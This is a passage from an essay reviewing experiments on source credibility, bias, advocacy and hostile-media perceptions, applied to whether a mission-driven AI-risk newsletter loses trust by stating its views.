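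Wood attributes the results to how people judge a speaker's motives. If the candidate's past is enough to explain his speech, listeners don't need to assume that the state of the river influenced it. If he argues against his old allies, the most likely remaining reason is that the facts persuaded him. This is an informal version of the Bayesian argument that unexpected positions are informative.

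Wood lists several earlier experiments with the same pattern, but adds that the expected effects did not always appear. One exception, a 1968 experiment by Koeske and Crano, compared a speaker who took the expected side with one about whom the audience had no expectations. The predictable speaker lost a little credibility but was just as persuasive. Most experiments of this type compare a predictable speaker with a surprising one, but an outlet deciding whether to publish its views needs to know how a predictable source compares with one whose views nobody knows. In that comparison, the loss of persuasiveness may be small.

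Wood also expected the benefit of surprise to have a limit. A listener can attribute a speaker's unexpected position to the facts only if she finds those facts plausible. If the claim is very far from what she believes, she may instead decide that the speaker is an extremist or is under pressure. A warning about human extinction from a magazine as cheerful as Arena might therefore impress people who are unsure about AI more than people who find the idea ridiculous.

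### The aid worker who knew the village

For decades after these experiments, many researchers kept treating bias as a form of untrustworthiness. Wallace, Wegener and Petty (2020), in *When Sources Honestly Provide Their Biased Opinion*, argued that this was a mistake. Two of their experiments showed that people distinguish between having a skewed perception and being dishonest. Three more found that bias can make a source less credible and less persuasive, beyond any effects of dishonesty, ignorance or being disliked.

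Courthouse News describes one of the experiments, in which 169 undergraduates read an invented story about an Ebola outbreak in the Congo. In the story, a team of aid workers had to send limited supplies either to the village where the outbreak began or to a larger city nearby. One of the team, Roger, argued for the village. Only some of the students learned that he had once served there with the Peace Corps, an American volunteer programme.

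The students who knew about Roger's past found his suggestion less credible. According to Wallace, participants saw all the aid workers as very honest and competent, but believed that Roger's experience kept him from judging the situation objectively. She compares him to a grandmother who says that her grandson is the best footballer around. People politely disbelieve her without suspecting her of lying.

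Roger had no money at stake and no employer to please. The students still counted it against him that he had lived in the village, though this might have given him useful knowledge of it. Hashim's past work for AI safety organisations is similar. It taught him a good deal about the subject, but it is also the first thing a critic would mention. If readers treat him as the students treated Roger, they will discount what he says even if he is open about that past, and they may only learn about it because he disclosed it.

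A tie of this kind probably matters less in ordinary reading than it did in the experiment. Roger's time in the village was the only difference between the two versions of the story, so it would have stood out, and the students knew little else about him. A regular reader of a newsletter has dozens of earlier articles to judge it by. The direction of the effect is easier to generalise than its size, especially since Eagly, Wood and Chaiken had found the same effect with a politician and a river.

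Being thought biased is better than being thought dishonest. Wallace told Courthouse News that a biased but honest source may give only one side of an issue, but people can at least use it to understand that side. Information from an untrustworthy source may never be useful. Ohio State University's *Is that news really "fake" or is it biased?* (2019) connected the findings to the debate over "fake news", in which people often accuse an outlet of lying when they really object to its slant. A mission-driven outlet that answers a charge of slant by insisting its articles are accurate is defending its honesty to people who may never have doubted it.

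### When a source changes sides

In a second 2020 paper, the same three psychologists studied sources that reverse their position. They found that a reversal is more surprising, and can be more persuasive, when people had thought the source was biased than when they had thought it was dishonest.

People have different expectations of biased and dishonest sources. They expect a biased source to keep saying the same thing, because its outlook slants every report the same way. They expect a dishonest source to say whatever suits it at the time, even if that contradicts what it said a few months earlier. If a columnist with a reputation for lying supports AI regulation after years of opposing it, readers can assume that somebody rewarded him for switching. If a sincere AI enthusiast makes the same switch, that explanation doesn't fit, and readers are more likely to think that he came across strong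 evidence.

A source can surprise people in this way only if they already know its position. An outlet that has never stated its view on AI gains no extra credibility by reporting that a feared danger turned out to be minor.

Surprise can also change how closely people read. Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2002) describe evidence that people examine a message less carefully when its source takes an unexpected position, apparently because they treat the position itself as a sign that the claim is true. People who enjoy thinking hard read carefully in any case. But surprise can also make people curious, and then they examine the arguments more closely than usual. An unexpected article with good evidence should do well either way, while one with thin evidence might persuade only inattentive readers.

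### An invented outlet with a good or bad reputation

Famous names such as Pravda carry many associations besides credibility, so for *When Do Sources Persuade?*, Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess (2022) invented an online news outlet called 24hr Nation and gave it different reputations with different readers. They ran the experiment in three waves in October and November 2020. Of the 2,497 Americans who took part in the first wave, 1,635 stayed to the end. Unlike the student samples in earlier experiments, the participants had a median age of 62.

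In the first wave, one group read that 24hr Nation's editorial team had won an award for independent journalism, another read that its owners had won the "Ignoble Press Award", and a control group saw only its name and logo. About a week later, the first group read in a report from a rating service, also invented, that the outlet met all nine standards of credibility and transparency, while the second group read that it severely violated basic standards. All three groups then read opinion pieces under 24hr Nation's name, or articles on unrelated subjects such as hiking.

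The reputations affected trust in 24hr Nation, with the bad one lowering it by about 0.55 points on a five-point scale. Around six days later, the effects were still about half as strong. People who heard good things about 24hr Nation also rated the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and USA Today slightly lower. Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess tentatively suggest that people may have a limited amount of trust to divide among the media.

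Opinions were much harder to move. One of the pieces argued for short-time work, a policy under which companies cut hours and the state replaces part of the lost pay. Few Americans had heard of it and it wasn't associated with either party, so theory predicted that readers would rely heavily on the source. The article had no measurable effect at first. By the third wave, those who had read it were 0.19 points more favourable to the policy on a five-point scale, but the effect did not detectably depend on their opinion of 24hr Nation.

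Reputation seemed to matter more for the partisan topics, gun control and tariffs, and mainly when the articles took the Republican side. The table compares people who read those articles with people who read non-political ones. A positive number means the articles moved opinion in the direction they argued for.

| Article | Readers told nothing about the outlet | Readers told it was credible |
|---|---|---|
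| For gun rights | −0.22 | +0.34 |
| For tariffs | −0.18 | +0.38 |

The difference for tariffs is statistically solid. The one for guns is weaker, and it is no longer significant once the analysis adjusts for readers' other characteristics. Readers who had heard bad things about 24hr Nation also seem to have been more open to its tariff article than readers who had heard nothing, although that result is less robust. If trust alone explained the effect, the first group should have been less open. Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess suggest that any information about the outlet, good or bad, may have made it feel more familiar.

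Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess conclude that large and lasting changes in trust did not produce consistent changes in persuasion, though their experiment may have been too small to detect modest ones. An outlet that loses half a point of trust by stating its views would not necessarily lose much influence over its readers, but it might lose some of the readers themselves. The researchers point out that credibility may affect which news people choose more than what they think after reading it, and participants in their experiment could not choose what to read.

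The experiment tested a reputation for quality. The awards and ratings described the outlet as accurate, transparent and independent, or as the reverse, but did not describe its outlook. Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess acknowledge that, in real life, trust in a news source may be so closely tied to its politics that an outlet with a reputation but no known leaning is artificial. Transformer is close to the opposite case, because readers can learn its leaning from its website but may have no independent information about its quality.

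### Does the discount fade?

If readers forget where they read something, a biased source might be at only a temporary disadvantage. In what psychologists call the sleeper effect, a message that people discount at first becomes more persuasive later, as they forget why they discounted it. Hovland and Weiss's results for distrusted sources seemed to show this effect, so an outlet might hope that readers will come to believe its warnings once they forget where they read them.

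There are several theories of how this happens. People may forget the source, or remember it but no longer think of it when the subject comes up. Hovland and Weiss preferred the second idea, because their result did not strictly require people to forget the name. A third theory treats the message and the warning about its source as opposing messages that fade at different speeds, with the warning fading faster when it comes last.

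Kumkale and Albarracín's pooled results show that the effect is real but occurs only under certain conditions. They measured changes in units of standard deviation, which allows comparison between studies that use different scales. By convention, 0.2 standard deviations is a small effect.

| Situation | Change in persuasion over time |
|---|---|
| Message with a reason to accept it, such as a credible source | −0.21 |
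| Message with any reason to discount it | +0.08 |
| No message at all | +0.08 |
| Reason to discount comes after the message, and people are able and motivated to think about it | about +0.25 |
| Discounting because of a non-credible source | +0.02 |
| Discounting because of a note that the message was false | +0.22 |

On average, people who discounted a message did not become more persuaded over time than people who had never seen it. The gap between credible and non-credible sources narrowed mostly because the credible ones lost ground. A true sleeper effect appeared when people had first taken in a strong message and only then learned why they should doubt it. They also needed to have read the message more than once, to know something about the subject or to have a personal stake in it. (The notes that called a message false always came at the end, which may be part of why they did better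 than non-credible sources.)

A newsletter is close to the worst case for this effect, because its name is at the top of every issue and subscribers already know its views. When people learned about a non-credible source before the message, Kumkale and Albarracín found practically no change (−0.02). *The continued influence effect and situation models* gives a possible reason. People who know the source from the start build its credibility into their picture of what happened, while those who learn about it later store it separately, and the link between the two decays.

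Hovland and Weiss did not expect a sleeper effect when a communicator and his position are so closely linked that one brings the other to mind. Anyone who follows AI policy probably links ControlAI and human extinction this closely. The effect is more plausible for someone who sees a claim in a screenshot, is impressed by it, and later learns that it came from a campaign group.

Discounting reduced persuasion in these studies but seldom removed it. Straight after reading a discounted message, people were 0.19 standard deviations closer to its position than people who had read nothing. At the later test, the difference was 0.30.

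### Readers who already have an opinion

The effect of a source's credibility also depends on whether readers already have an opinion on the subject. *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) combined 54 sets of results from studies that gave people the same message from either a credible or a non-credible source. About half of the studies concerned subjects on which participants could hardly have had an opinion, such as an invented product or peace talks between two unfamiliar countries. The rest concerned familiar ones such as abortion, gun control or toothbrushing.

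The source of a message most influenced people who had no opinion beforehand and could not easily form one from the message itself, because they knew little about the subject or read the message only once. Its influence on them faded quickly over the following weeks. Among people who already had an opinion, neither knowledge of the subject nor the number of times they read the message changed the source's influence. Kumkale and colleagues think that people consider their existing opinions and the content of a message a better basis for judgment than who sent it, and rely on the source when they have no other basis.

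This result may be compatible with the 24hr Nation experiment, even though the outlet's reputation made no difference there on the one subject that was new to most people. The article on short-time work made a full case for the policy, so a reader with no opinion could have formed one from the arguments. That experiment may also have missed a small effect. For AI, the comparison suggests that an outlet's reputation matters most when a newcomer reads a headline or a bare claim that she can't assess, such as a probability of catastrophe. It should matter less to a congressional aide who has followed the subject for two years and reads the whole article.

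Having no opinion is also different from being torn. Zemborain and Johar (2007), in *Attitudinal Ambivalence and Openness to Persuasion*, found that people with strongly mixed feelings did not distinguish between a more and a less reliable source when forming an impression of a political candidate, while people with less mixed feelings did. Someone who finds the arguments for and against AI risk equally compelling may therefore be easy for either side to sway, whatever she thinks of the outlet.

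A highly credible source may even be a disadvantage with readers who already agree. Two experiments in *The persuasive effects of source credibility* (Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt, 1978) found that high credibility helped in some conditions, made no difference in others, and in others persuaded less well than low credibility. The paper explains this by the thoughts people have in response to a message, and their initial opinion is an important part of the explanation. A reader who already worries about AI may relax when a famous scientist argues her side, but start thinking of further arguments when a less credible advocate does.

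### From a classroom to a subscription

Most of the evidence on discounting comes from university students, who made up 88% of the samples in Kumkale and Albarracín's collection. In the same collection, 94% of the studies took place in a laboratory or classroom. The groups that received a reason to discount the message had a median of 27 people, too few to detect a small effect reliably. The 24hr Nation experiment avoided these problems and found the least consistent effects on opinion.

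Students in a classroom read what the researcher hands them. Hovland and Weiss called their students a captive audience and wanted someone to repeat the experiment with people who chose their own reading. Outside the laboratory, people can ignore an outlet they think is biased. Experiments like these therefore don't measure what may be the largest drawback of stating a view, which is losing readers who would have found the articles persuasive.

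Using invented sources probably shifts the results in the opposite direction. Roger and 24hr Nation had no track record, so participants could judge them only by what the researchers supplied. Readers of a real outlet can also judge it by its past coverage, and may have noticed whether it corrects errors or reports good news.

Researchers can learn little about a weekly publication from a single exposure. People who read an outlet repeatedly have more chance to judge its arguments for themselves, so the source should matter less. They also learn how predictable the outlet is, so they should discount it more. Newsletter subscribers are more like the newspaper readers in Knight and Chiang's study of endorsements than like students in a classroom.

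## What happens to trust when scientists and journalists state their values

In most of the experiments so far, researchers told participants about a source's outlook. An outlet that discloses its view itself might hope for some credit for its candour. Researchers have tested this mainly with scientists, who, like reporters, depend on a reputation for setting their opinions aside.

### Arguing for a policy

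The most reassuring result for outspoken people comes from an experiment on climate advocacy. In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University asked more than 1,200 American adults to read the biography of an invented climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts. A co-author describes the experiment in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. Each participant saw one of six levels of advocacy, according to Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*. Kotcher and colleagues reported in 2017 that advocacy had little or no effect on Wilson's credibility unless he argued for nuclear power.

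Cutting carbon dioxide emissions is also a policy, but scientists can safely support widely accepted measures like this one, according to *Advocacy*, which reports interviews with 47 climate scientists. Readers probably assume that climate scientists want lower emissions, so they learn little about one who says so. Support for nuclear power is more contested and may also have surprised them. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reported that the climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings but warned colleagues not to take them as "a green light" to say anything they liked.

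Advocacy can even make scientists more credible if the proposal is mild enough. *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) compared scientists who only gave information with scientists who also proposed an uncontroversial or a controversial solution. Climate scientists who suggested education campaigns became more credible than those who only gave information, but the gain disappeared when they recommended regulation, according to the review of earlier work in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026).

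Thürmer and colleagues then tested how people judge activist scientists. In their first experiment, 491 Americans read profiles of two environmental scientists. One attended rallies, wrote to politicians and saw no strong divide between research and activism. The other gave interviews and public lectures "as a neutral expert". Participants rated the activist as slightly less competent (an effect of about 0.15 standard deviations) and more hypocritical, but found both equally persuasive. The second experiment, with 636 people, compared a scientist who had helped block a railway until police made arrests with one who only taught and did research. Participants again rated the activist as less competent and more hypocritical, and they also trusted the activist's field less.

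The first of these experiments resembles an outlet's real choice, because the other scientist claimed to be neutral instead of saying nothing. The openly committed scientist did only slightly worse than the one who claimed neutrality. Every participant saw both profiles, which invites comparison, so the difference might be even smaller for someone who sees only one.

Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, gave 2,856 Americans accounts of protests against oil and gas drilling. They found no sign that a scientist who joined a protest was seen as less credible than one who only endorsed it. But they did not ask about a scientist who did neither, so their result can't show whether taking a side reduced credibility in either case.

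### Admitting a value

A source can also state its values without advocating a policy. In *Values in environmental research*, Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017) tested how this affects trust, using bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in plastics whose health effects scientists dispute. In the first of two online experiments, 494 Americans saw the last slide of a talk by a fictional scientist, Dr. Riley Spence, who concluded either that BPA harms people or that it doesn't. In some versions, Spence also stated a priority, either public health or economic growth. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they trusted Spence to do things such as report all sides of the research fairly.

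Participants trusted Spence 0.46 points less when he said he put public health first and 0.89 points less when he said he put growth first. No group of participants trusted him measurably more for stating a priority, even when they shared it.

For the second experiment, Elliott and colleagues recruited 482 new participants and had Spence recommend stronger or weaker regulation of BPA instead of assessing the science. A stated concern for growth still cost him about a point, but a stated concern for health no longer had a detectable effect overall. The table shows how much trust he gained or lost by saying that he put health first:

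| Participant's priority | Spence's conclusion | When assessing the science | When recommending a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health | Harm, or more regulation | −0.92 | −0.06 |
| Public health | No harm, or less regulation | −0.19 | −0.41 |
| Economic growth | Harm, or more regulation | −0.42 | −0.57 |
| Economic growth | No harm, or less regulation | −0.47 | −0.48 |

The top row is the closest match to an outlet that worries about AI and reports a danger to readers who are also worried. Participants who put health first trusted Spence almost a point less when he admitted to the same priority and then found harm. The admission barely lowered their trust when he recommended regulation. Elliott and colleagues had expected something like this, since many people think that values belong in policy advice but not in science. By that reasoning, an outlet's stated view might reduce trust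 in its news reports more than in its opinion columns.

But only the −0.92 is statistically distinguishable from zero. Each group had between 67 and 171 people, so most of the differences between rows could be due to chance, and Elliott and colleagues call their results exploratory.

Spence's conclusion affected trust more than his statement of values did. In the first experiment, participants trusted him 1.33 points more when he found harm than when he found none, nearly three times the trust he lost by saying that he put health first. People may see a warning about a commercial product as more honest than a finding of no harm. But BPA is an everyday chemical, and the participants were younger and more liberal than the country as a whole, so warnings about human extinction may not increase trust in the same way.

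### Taking a party's side

Sources lose much more trust when they side with a political party, mostly among that party's opponents. The scientific journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden for US president in 2020. The following summer, Zhang (2023) recruited 4,260 Americans for *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*. Zhang told half of them about the endorsement, while the other half read about Nature's new visual design.

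The endorsement lowered Trump supporters' ratings of how well informed Nature was by 0.85 standard deviations and of how unbiased it was by 0.63. Biden supporters rated Nature slightly better informed (by 0.11) but no less biased. The gap in trust between the two groups grew to 2 to 3.5 times its original size, depending on the question.

Zhang also offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new COVID variants. In the control group, 37% of Trump supporters asked for Nature's articles, compared with about 23% of those who had learned of the endorsement. Learning of the endorsement had no detectable effect on Biden supporters' requests. It also had no detectable effect on either group's view of the editorial's subject, which was how the two candidates handled the pandemic and used science.

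Correcting for bias alone doesn't seem to explain why Trump supporters came to think Nature less well informed, because a journal can lean toward the Democrats and still understand vaccines. Readers also judge a source by what it claims, as in Bovens and Hartmann's model. Someone who thinks Trump handled the pandemic well will think Nature has made a serious mistake, and may reasonably wonder what else it gets wrong.

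One of Zhang's results fits this explanation. Trump supporters who had not expected Nature to endorse anyone lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had endorsed someone. If the message had only annoyed people by reminding them of politics, their expectations shouldn't have mattered. An outlet that has stated its view since its first issue is therefore less likely to lose the trust of regular readers than of newcomers who took it for an ordinary news site.

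When a journal endorses a candidate, it may lose trust among moderates as well as opponents. *Presidential Candidate Endorsements by Scientific Journal Decrease Trust in Science* (Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments with 6,281 people, using statements that journals made before the 2020 and 2024 elections. According to Pielke's *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions*, participants read a neutral description of a journal, either alone or with excerpts from its endorsement. Conservatives and moderates who read the excerpts trusted science less, while liberals' trust barely changed.

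Individual scientists lose trust in a similar way. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, showed 1,704 Americans five invented scientists, whose Twitter biographies and posts ranged from strongly Democratic to strongly Republican. The table compares each scientist's credibility with that of a politically neutral one:

| Scientist's posts | All participants | Democrats | Republicans |
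|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly Democratic | −11% | little difference | −26% |
| Moderately Democratic | −7% | little difference | −16% |
| Moderately Republican | −9% | −18% | +3% |
| Strongly Republican | −39% | −60% | −12% |

A second sample of 2,000 people gave almost the same results. The posts dealt with different subjects, so part of the gap between −39% and −11% may be due to the posts rather than the party. Either way, even Republicans found the strongly Republican scientist less credible than the neutral one.

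The experiment also offers evidence on whether people will read a source they distrust, which the classroom experiments could not test. Democrats were 69% less willing to read an opinion piece by the strongly Republican scientist than one by the neutral scientist. Republicans were up to 30% less willing to read pieces by the Democratic scientists.

Scientists overestimate how much trust they lose by sharing political opinions on social media. Alabrese and colleagues surveyed 128 scientists, who guessed on average that trust would fall by 30%, but the measured loss was 16.6%.

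### Newsrooms that reveal their politics

*In Diversity We Trust* (DuBosar, Hmielowski and Rasul, 2025) came closer to testing an outlet with a stated view. In three experiments, some participants saw a chart of the politics of an outlet's journalists. The first chart divided the journalists into liberals and conservatives, and the later ones divided them by party affiliation. Petrova (2025) explains in *A newsroom's political makeup affects public trust, study finds* that two of the experiments used a real programme, The National Desk, and the third used an invented outlet, Independent News Network.

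When either party dominated a newsroom, participants trusted it less, were less willing to use it, and were more inclined to avoid it. Democrats and Republicans strongly distrusted newsrooms full of their opponents but gave no extra trust to newsrooms full of their allies. A perfectly balanced newsroom did no better than one whose politics participants didn't know, so advertising its balance would not have helped.

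The chart is a poor match for an outlet like Transformer. It shows the journalists' politics, whereas a standards page states the outlet's view of its subject and can explain how the editors guard against their own bias. Participants also never read any articles, so they could judge the newsroom only by its label.

Readers have responded better to other kinds of openness. In an experiment on three news topics, readers found a news organisation more credible, regardless of their politics, when it told them about the author and explained why and how the story came about. In another, 885 Americans rated the journalist, the story and the organisation highest when such an explanation came with a photograph and only a little personal information about the journalist. The three ratings peaked together, which suggests that readers don't sharply distinguish between a reporter and her employer. But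 neither experiment tested what happens when the reporter discloses an opinion on the subject of the story.

### Why some stated views cost more than others

Party politics probably explains most of why Nature lost a great deal of trust among Trump supporters while Dr. Wilson lost almost none. Zhang's own explanation uses Donner's scale of advocacy, on which telling people how to vote is close to the top and supporting a policy is lower down.

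The scale doesn't explain all of these results. Nuclear power and emission cuts are both policies, but only support for nuclear power hurt Wilson. Merely stating priorities is lower on the scale than calling for regulation, yet Spence lost more by stating his concern for health when he described the science than when he gave policy advice. How contested a position is, and whether readers think it belongs in that kind of work, seem to matter at least as much as how far it goes.

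When readers agree with a source's stated views, the source loses less credibility but gains little. Biden supporters barely raised their opinion of Nature, and partisans did not reward newsrooms on their own side. An outlet that announces a partisan view to an evenly divided audience should expect its average credibility to fall. Weaker evidence from Elliott and colleagues suggests that even agreement doesn't always protect a source.

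Expertise in a topic affects credibility less than scientists suppose. In the survey by Alabrese and colleagues, scientists thought it acceptable to voice political opinions on their own subject but not on others. But the American participants found a scientist no more credible when the topic of the post matched the scientist's field.

In another test by Alabrese and colleagues, some participants saw an economist post about economic theory, and others saw him post new research on how certain policies had damaged migrants' health. Republicans found him 12% less credible when he posted the migrant research, although he had kept to economics and given no opinion, while Democrats found him 8.6% more credible. Adding "advocate for equality" to his biography lowered his credibility among Republicans by only about another 5%, while adding "proud patriot" raised it by about 5%.

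The subject of the economist's research thus did more damage than his political label. An outlet that doesn't state its views may not avoid the penalty for long if readers infer them from its coverage. Someone who reads ten stories about the dangers of AI will conclude that the editors are worried, whether or not the outlet has a standards page.

Based on this evidence, Transformer should lose little trust by saying there is a "non-negligible chance" of transformative AI. The 2024 statement that "we need to regulate it" is riskier, at least with readers who oppose regulation, and endorsing a candidate would be riskier still. The risk also depends on events outside the newsroom. If the two American parties took opposite sides on AI regulation, a previously harmless sentence could start to drive away half the audience.

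### Admitting a view or practising impartiality

People who want journalists and scientists to state their views usually start from the idea that everyone has some. Pelley (2014), in *Science and Policy*, reported on a commentary arguing that value judgments are an intrinsic part of research and that scientists should declare theirs. Elliott and colleagues point out that values can influence which questions scientists ask, how much evidence they demand and how they word their findings. The same is true of editors, and an editor who claims to have no viewpoint hides something that readers could have used to judge her work.

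*Beyond Objectivity*, a report from Arizona State University's journalism school, argues that the traditional notion of objectivity no longer defines the highest standards of journalism. It does not call for reporters to campaign, and it urges newsrooms to adopt a credible policy on journalists' political activities and to show readers how they did their work.

A defender of impartiality can agree that everyone has values. Judges have political opinions too, but the public expects them to follow procedures that limit how much those opinions affect their rulings. On this view, journalists are impartial when they look for evidence against their own story, give critics a fair hearing and keep their opinions out of the report. Trusting News, which works with newsrooms, similarly aims to earn trust across the political spectrum. It has surveyed and interviewed right-leaning people about local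 news and developed a checklist to help journalists avoid polarising coverage.

According to Pielke, about 60% of the members of the US National Academy of Sciences signed a petition against President Reagan's missile defence programme in the 1980s. Frank Press, the Academy's president at the time, later told Pielke that this was why the Academy never studied the programme. Politicians would have dismissed even a balanced committee's report, because the Academy seemed to have already picked a side.

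Pielke thinks that individual experts may say what they like, but that an institution whose authority comes from serving everyone should not side with one part of the public against another. A mission-driven outlet doesn't have that kind of authority to lose. Lacking it, the outlet is also badly placed to settle an argument between people who fear AI and people who don't, which would take a newsroom that both sides trusted.

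Others think some things are worth saying even if saying them reduces trust. After Zhang's study, Nature's editors conceded that endorsements "might not always win hearts and minds" but maintained that science must speak out when candidates threaten "a retreat from reason" (quoted in Stewart-Williams, *Should Scientific Organizations Endorse*). *Science shouldn't be political* (2026) concludes instead that scientists should stay out of politics except in rare cases where science gains more public trust than it loses.

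The public is also divided. Thürmer and colleagues cite a survey in which 51% of Americans agreed that scientists should take an active role in policy debates (67% of Democrats but only 35% of Republicans). Journalists seem to want openness but also see a risk in it. More than half of the 135 journalists whom Alabrese and colleagues surveyed thought an article should disclose a scientist's political leaning, and that featuring a politically active scientist could affect a newspaper's credibility.

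Much of this disagreement comes from confusing credibility with reliability. The experiments show that people often trust a source less after it states a view, but the source may deserve less trust, as the slanted outlet did in the earlier worked example. Nobody can say whether participants marked Dr. Spence down by the right amount, because he has no real record to compare with their ratings. Zhang's experiment gives the best reason to suspect that people sometimes overcorrect, since Trump supporters turned down information about vaccines because of an editorial about an election.

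The experiments also don't show that impartial practice earns trust. The neutral scientists had only avoided political posts, and the balanced newsroom had only a chart. Participants never saw either handle a difficult story fairly. An outlet can also state its view and follow procedures meant to keep that view from distorting its reports, as Transformer does. None of these experiments compared such an outlet with one that followed the same procedures without stating its view.

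## How supporters, opponents and the undecided respond, and when warnings backfire

An outlet that takes a side on AI reaches some readers who already fear the technology, some who think the fear is overblown, and many who have never formed a view. Average reactions can hide large differences between these groups, as with Nature's endorsement of Biden.

### Readers who already worry about AI

People tend to choose news that agrees with them, a habit researchers call selective exposure. The usual explanation is that conflicting information makes people uncomfortable. Metzger, Hartsell and Flanagin (2015), in *Cognitive Dissonance or Credibility?*, tested another one, that people find congenial sources more credible. They showed 2,146 American adults a news website with a story about either gay marriage or public funding for Planned Parenthood. Some sites leaned conservative (such as Fox News),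 some leaned liberal (such as NPR), and others were balanced (such as CNN). The table gives the average answers of liberals and conservatives on scales from 1 to 5:

| | Opposing source | Congenial source | Balanced source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the source | 2.31 | 3.05 | 3.14 |
| Likelihood of using it again | 1.70 | 2.52 | 2.34 |
| Discomfort | 2.92 | 2.36 | 2.58 |

In a study by Metzger and colleagues, participants found sources that shared their views about as credible as balanced ones, and were about equally willing to return to either. The researchers had expected people to find the like-minded sources more credible, because some earlier research suggested that people overlook bias they agree with. Even opposing sources caused only mild discomfort, so low credibility seems to explain better than discomfort why people avoid them.

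The analysis excluded anyone who misjudged which way the website leaned, and fewer than half of the participants remained in the main comparison, so the result is a poor guide to the general public. A liberal who thinks NPR is neutral, for example, might rate it above a balanced source, but the analysis would have excluded her. The result is more applicable to an outlet that publishes its view, because its readers are more likely to know which way it leans. It suggests that a worried reader would trust such an outlet about as much as a neutral one. In the experiments with charts of newsroom politics, partisans likewise gave no extra trust to newsrooms full of their allies.

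Whether the outlet can make a reader more worried probably depends on how much she already reads. In *Media Measurement Matters*, Wittenberg, Baum and colleagues recorded which news sites some 3,350 Americans had visited in the month before an experiment. Participants then read either two articles on education policy, labelled as coming from Fox News or MSNBC, or two about grocery shopping from the Food Network. People whose browsing leaned liberal became more liberal on education after reading MSNBC, and people whose browsing leaned conservative became marginally more conservative after reading Fox.

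But when Wittenberg and colleagues counted only visits to "hard news", such as politics, the views of people with one-sided news diets no longer shifted reliably in response to either outlet. By analogy, someone who worries about AI but mostly reads about gadgets might become more worried after a few issues of Transformer, but someone who reads about AI policy every day has probably heard the arguments already.

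Supporters may matter more for the articles they share than for any change in their own opinions. In the same experiment, people with one-sided media diets were more willing to share and discuss articles from the outlet on their own side than articles about groceries. A worried subscriber whose opinion doesn't change may still send an article to a friend who would never have looked for it.

### Readers who think the worry is overblown

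A sceptic will probably think an outlet like Transformer is biased, but she might think the same of a neutral one. People on opposite sides of an issue each find the same coverage biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. Vallone, Ross and Lepper demonstrated this in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985) by showing 144 Stanford students 36 minutes of American network coverage of the 1982 massacre of civilians in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in Beirut. Of the students, 68 were generally pro-Israeli, 27 were generally pro-Arab, and 49 were neutral or had mixed feelings.

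| Students' judgments | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would turn against Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

The two sides disagreed partly about what a fair report would contain. Someone who thinks nearly all the evidence favours her side will think a report that gives both sides equal weight is slanted. But the students also disagreed about what they had just watched, and gave different counts of favourable and unfavourable references. When Vallone and colleagues adjusted for this, the two sides still differed over how fair the programmes were, so both kinds of disagreement seem to contribute.

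Among the committed students, those who said they knew most about the conflict saw the most bias against their side. They may have had more facts in mind that they thought a fair programme should have included. If the same is true of AI, a machine-learning engineer who thinks the risks are hype will be harder to satisfy than a casual sceptic.

The effect doesn't appear on every subject. Vallone and colleagues had looked for it after the 1980 presidential election, using newspaper and magazine articles, and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few of those participants still felt strongly about either candidate. Partisans in the experiment by Metzger and colleagues also found balanced coverage credible, perhaps because they cared less about the issues than the Stanford students did. The dissertation *Explicating the Hostile Media Perception* describes three experiments on soda taxes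 and vaccination, and concludes that distrust of the source is perhaps necessary for the effect but not sufficient.

An outlet that hid its view would therefore gain less with committed sceptics than it might hope. Even if it gave equal space to the benefits and dangers of AI, it might still look alarmist to someone who thinks the dangers are imaginary. Stating a cautious view could also irritate the outlet's own side. A campaigner who expects superintelligence to kill everyone might find the phrase "non-negligible chance" cowardly.

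What the outlet prints can soften a sceptic's distrust. In the experiment by Metzger and colleagues, people who read an opposing story on an opposing website gave the source a credibility of 2.18, the lowest of any group. When either the story or the website was balanced and the other was opposing, the score was 2.89, close to the 2.97 for a congenial story on a congenial website. (The group that gave the 2.89 combines balanced stories on opposing sites with opposing stories on balanced sites, so the effect of a balanced story alone could be smaller.)

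Sceptics may also dislike such an outlet partly because they don't know it. Political Science Now describes three survey experiments that used Fox News and the Huffington Post to study hostility toward the other side's media. The researchers argue that people rarely see those outlets and so exaggerate how unfair or dangerous they are. Coverage that contradicted the stereotype reduced the hostility, but an outlet must first get sceptics to read its work to benefit from this.

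### Persuading people who would rather read something else

It is hard to measure how partisan news affects people who avoid it. Comparing Fox viewers with everyone else doesn't isolate the effect of watching, because people who choose Fox already differ from people who don't. Assigning articles at random reveals the average effect, but not whether it comes from people who would ever have chosen that outlet. *Persuading the enemy* (De Benedictis-Kessner, Berinsky and colleagues, 2019) combined viewer choice with random assignment.

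The researchers first asked 7,298 Americans whether they would rather read an article from Fox News, MSNBC or the Food Network. After some unrelated questions, half the participants chose an article and the others received one at random. The Fox and MSNBC articles were almost identical, except that Fox opposed legalising marijuana and MSNBC supported it. The Food Network articles were about groceries. Everyone then answered ten questions about marijuana and drug policy. On a 100-point scale combining the answers, people who chose Fox were 16 points more conservative than people who chose MSNBC.

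| Participants' preferred outlet | Effect of reading Fox instead of MSNBC |
|---|---|
| Food Network | about 4 points more conservative |
| Fox News | 3.5 points more conservative |
| MSNBC | 1.8 points more conservative (not distinguishable from zero) |

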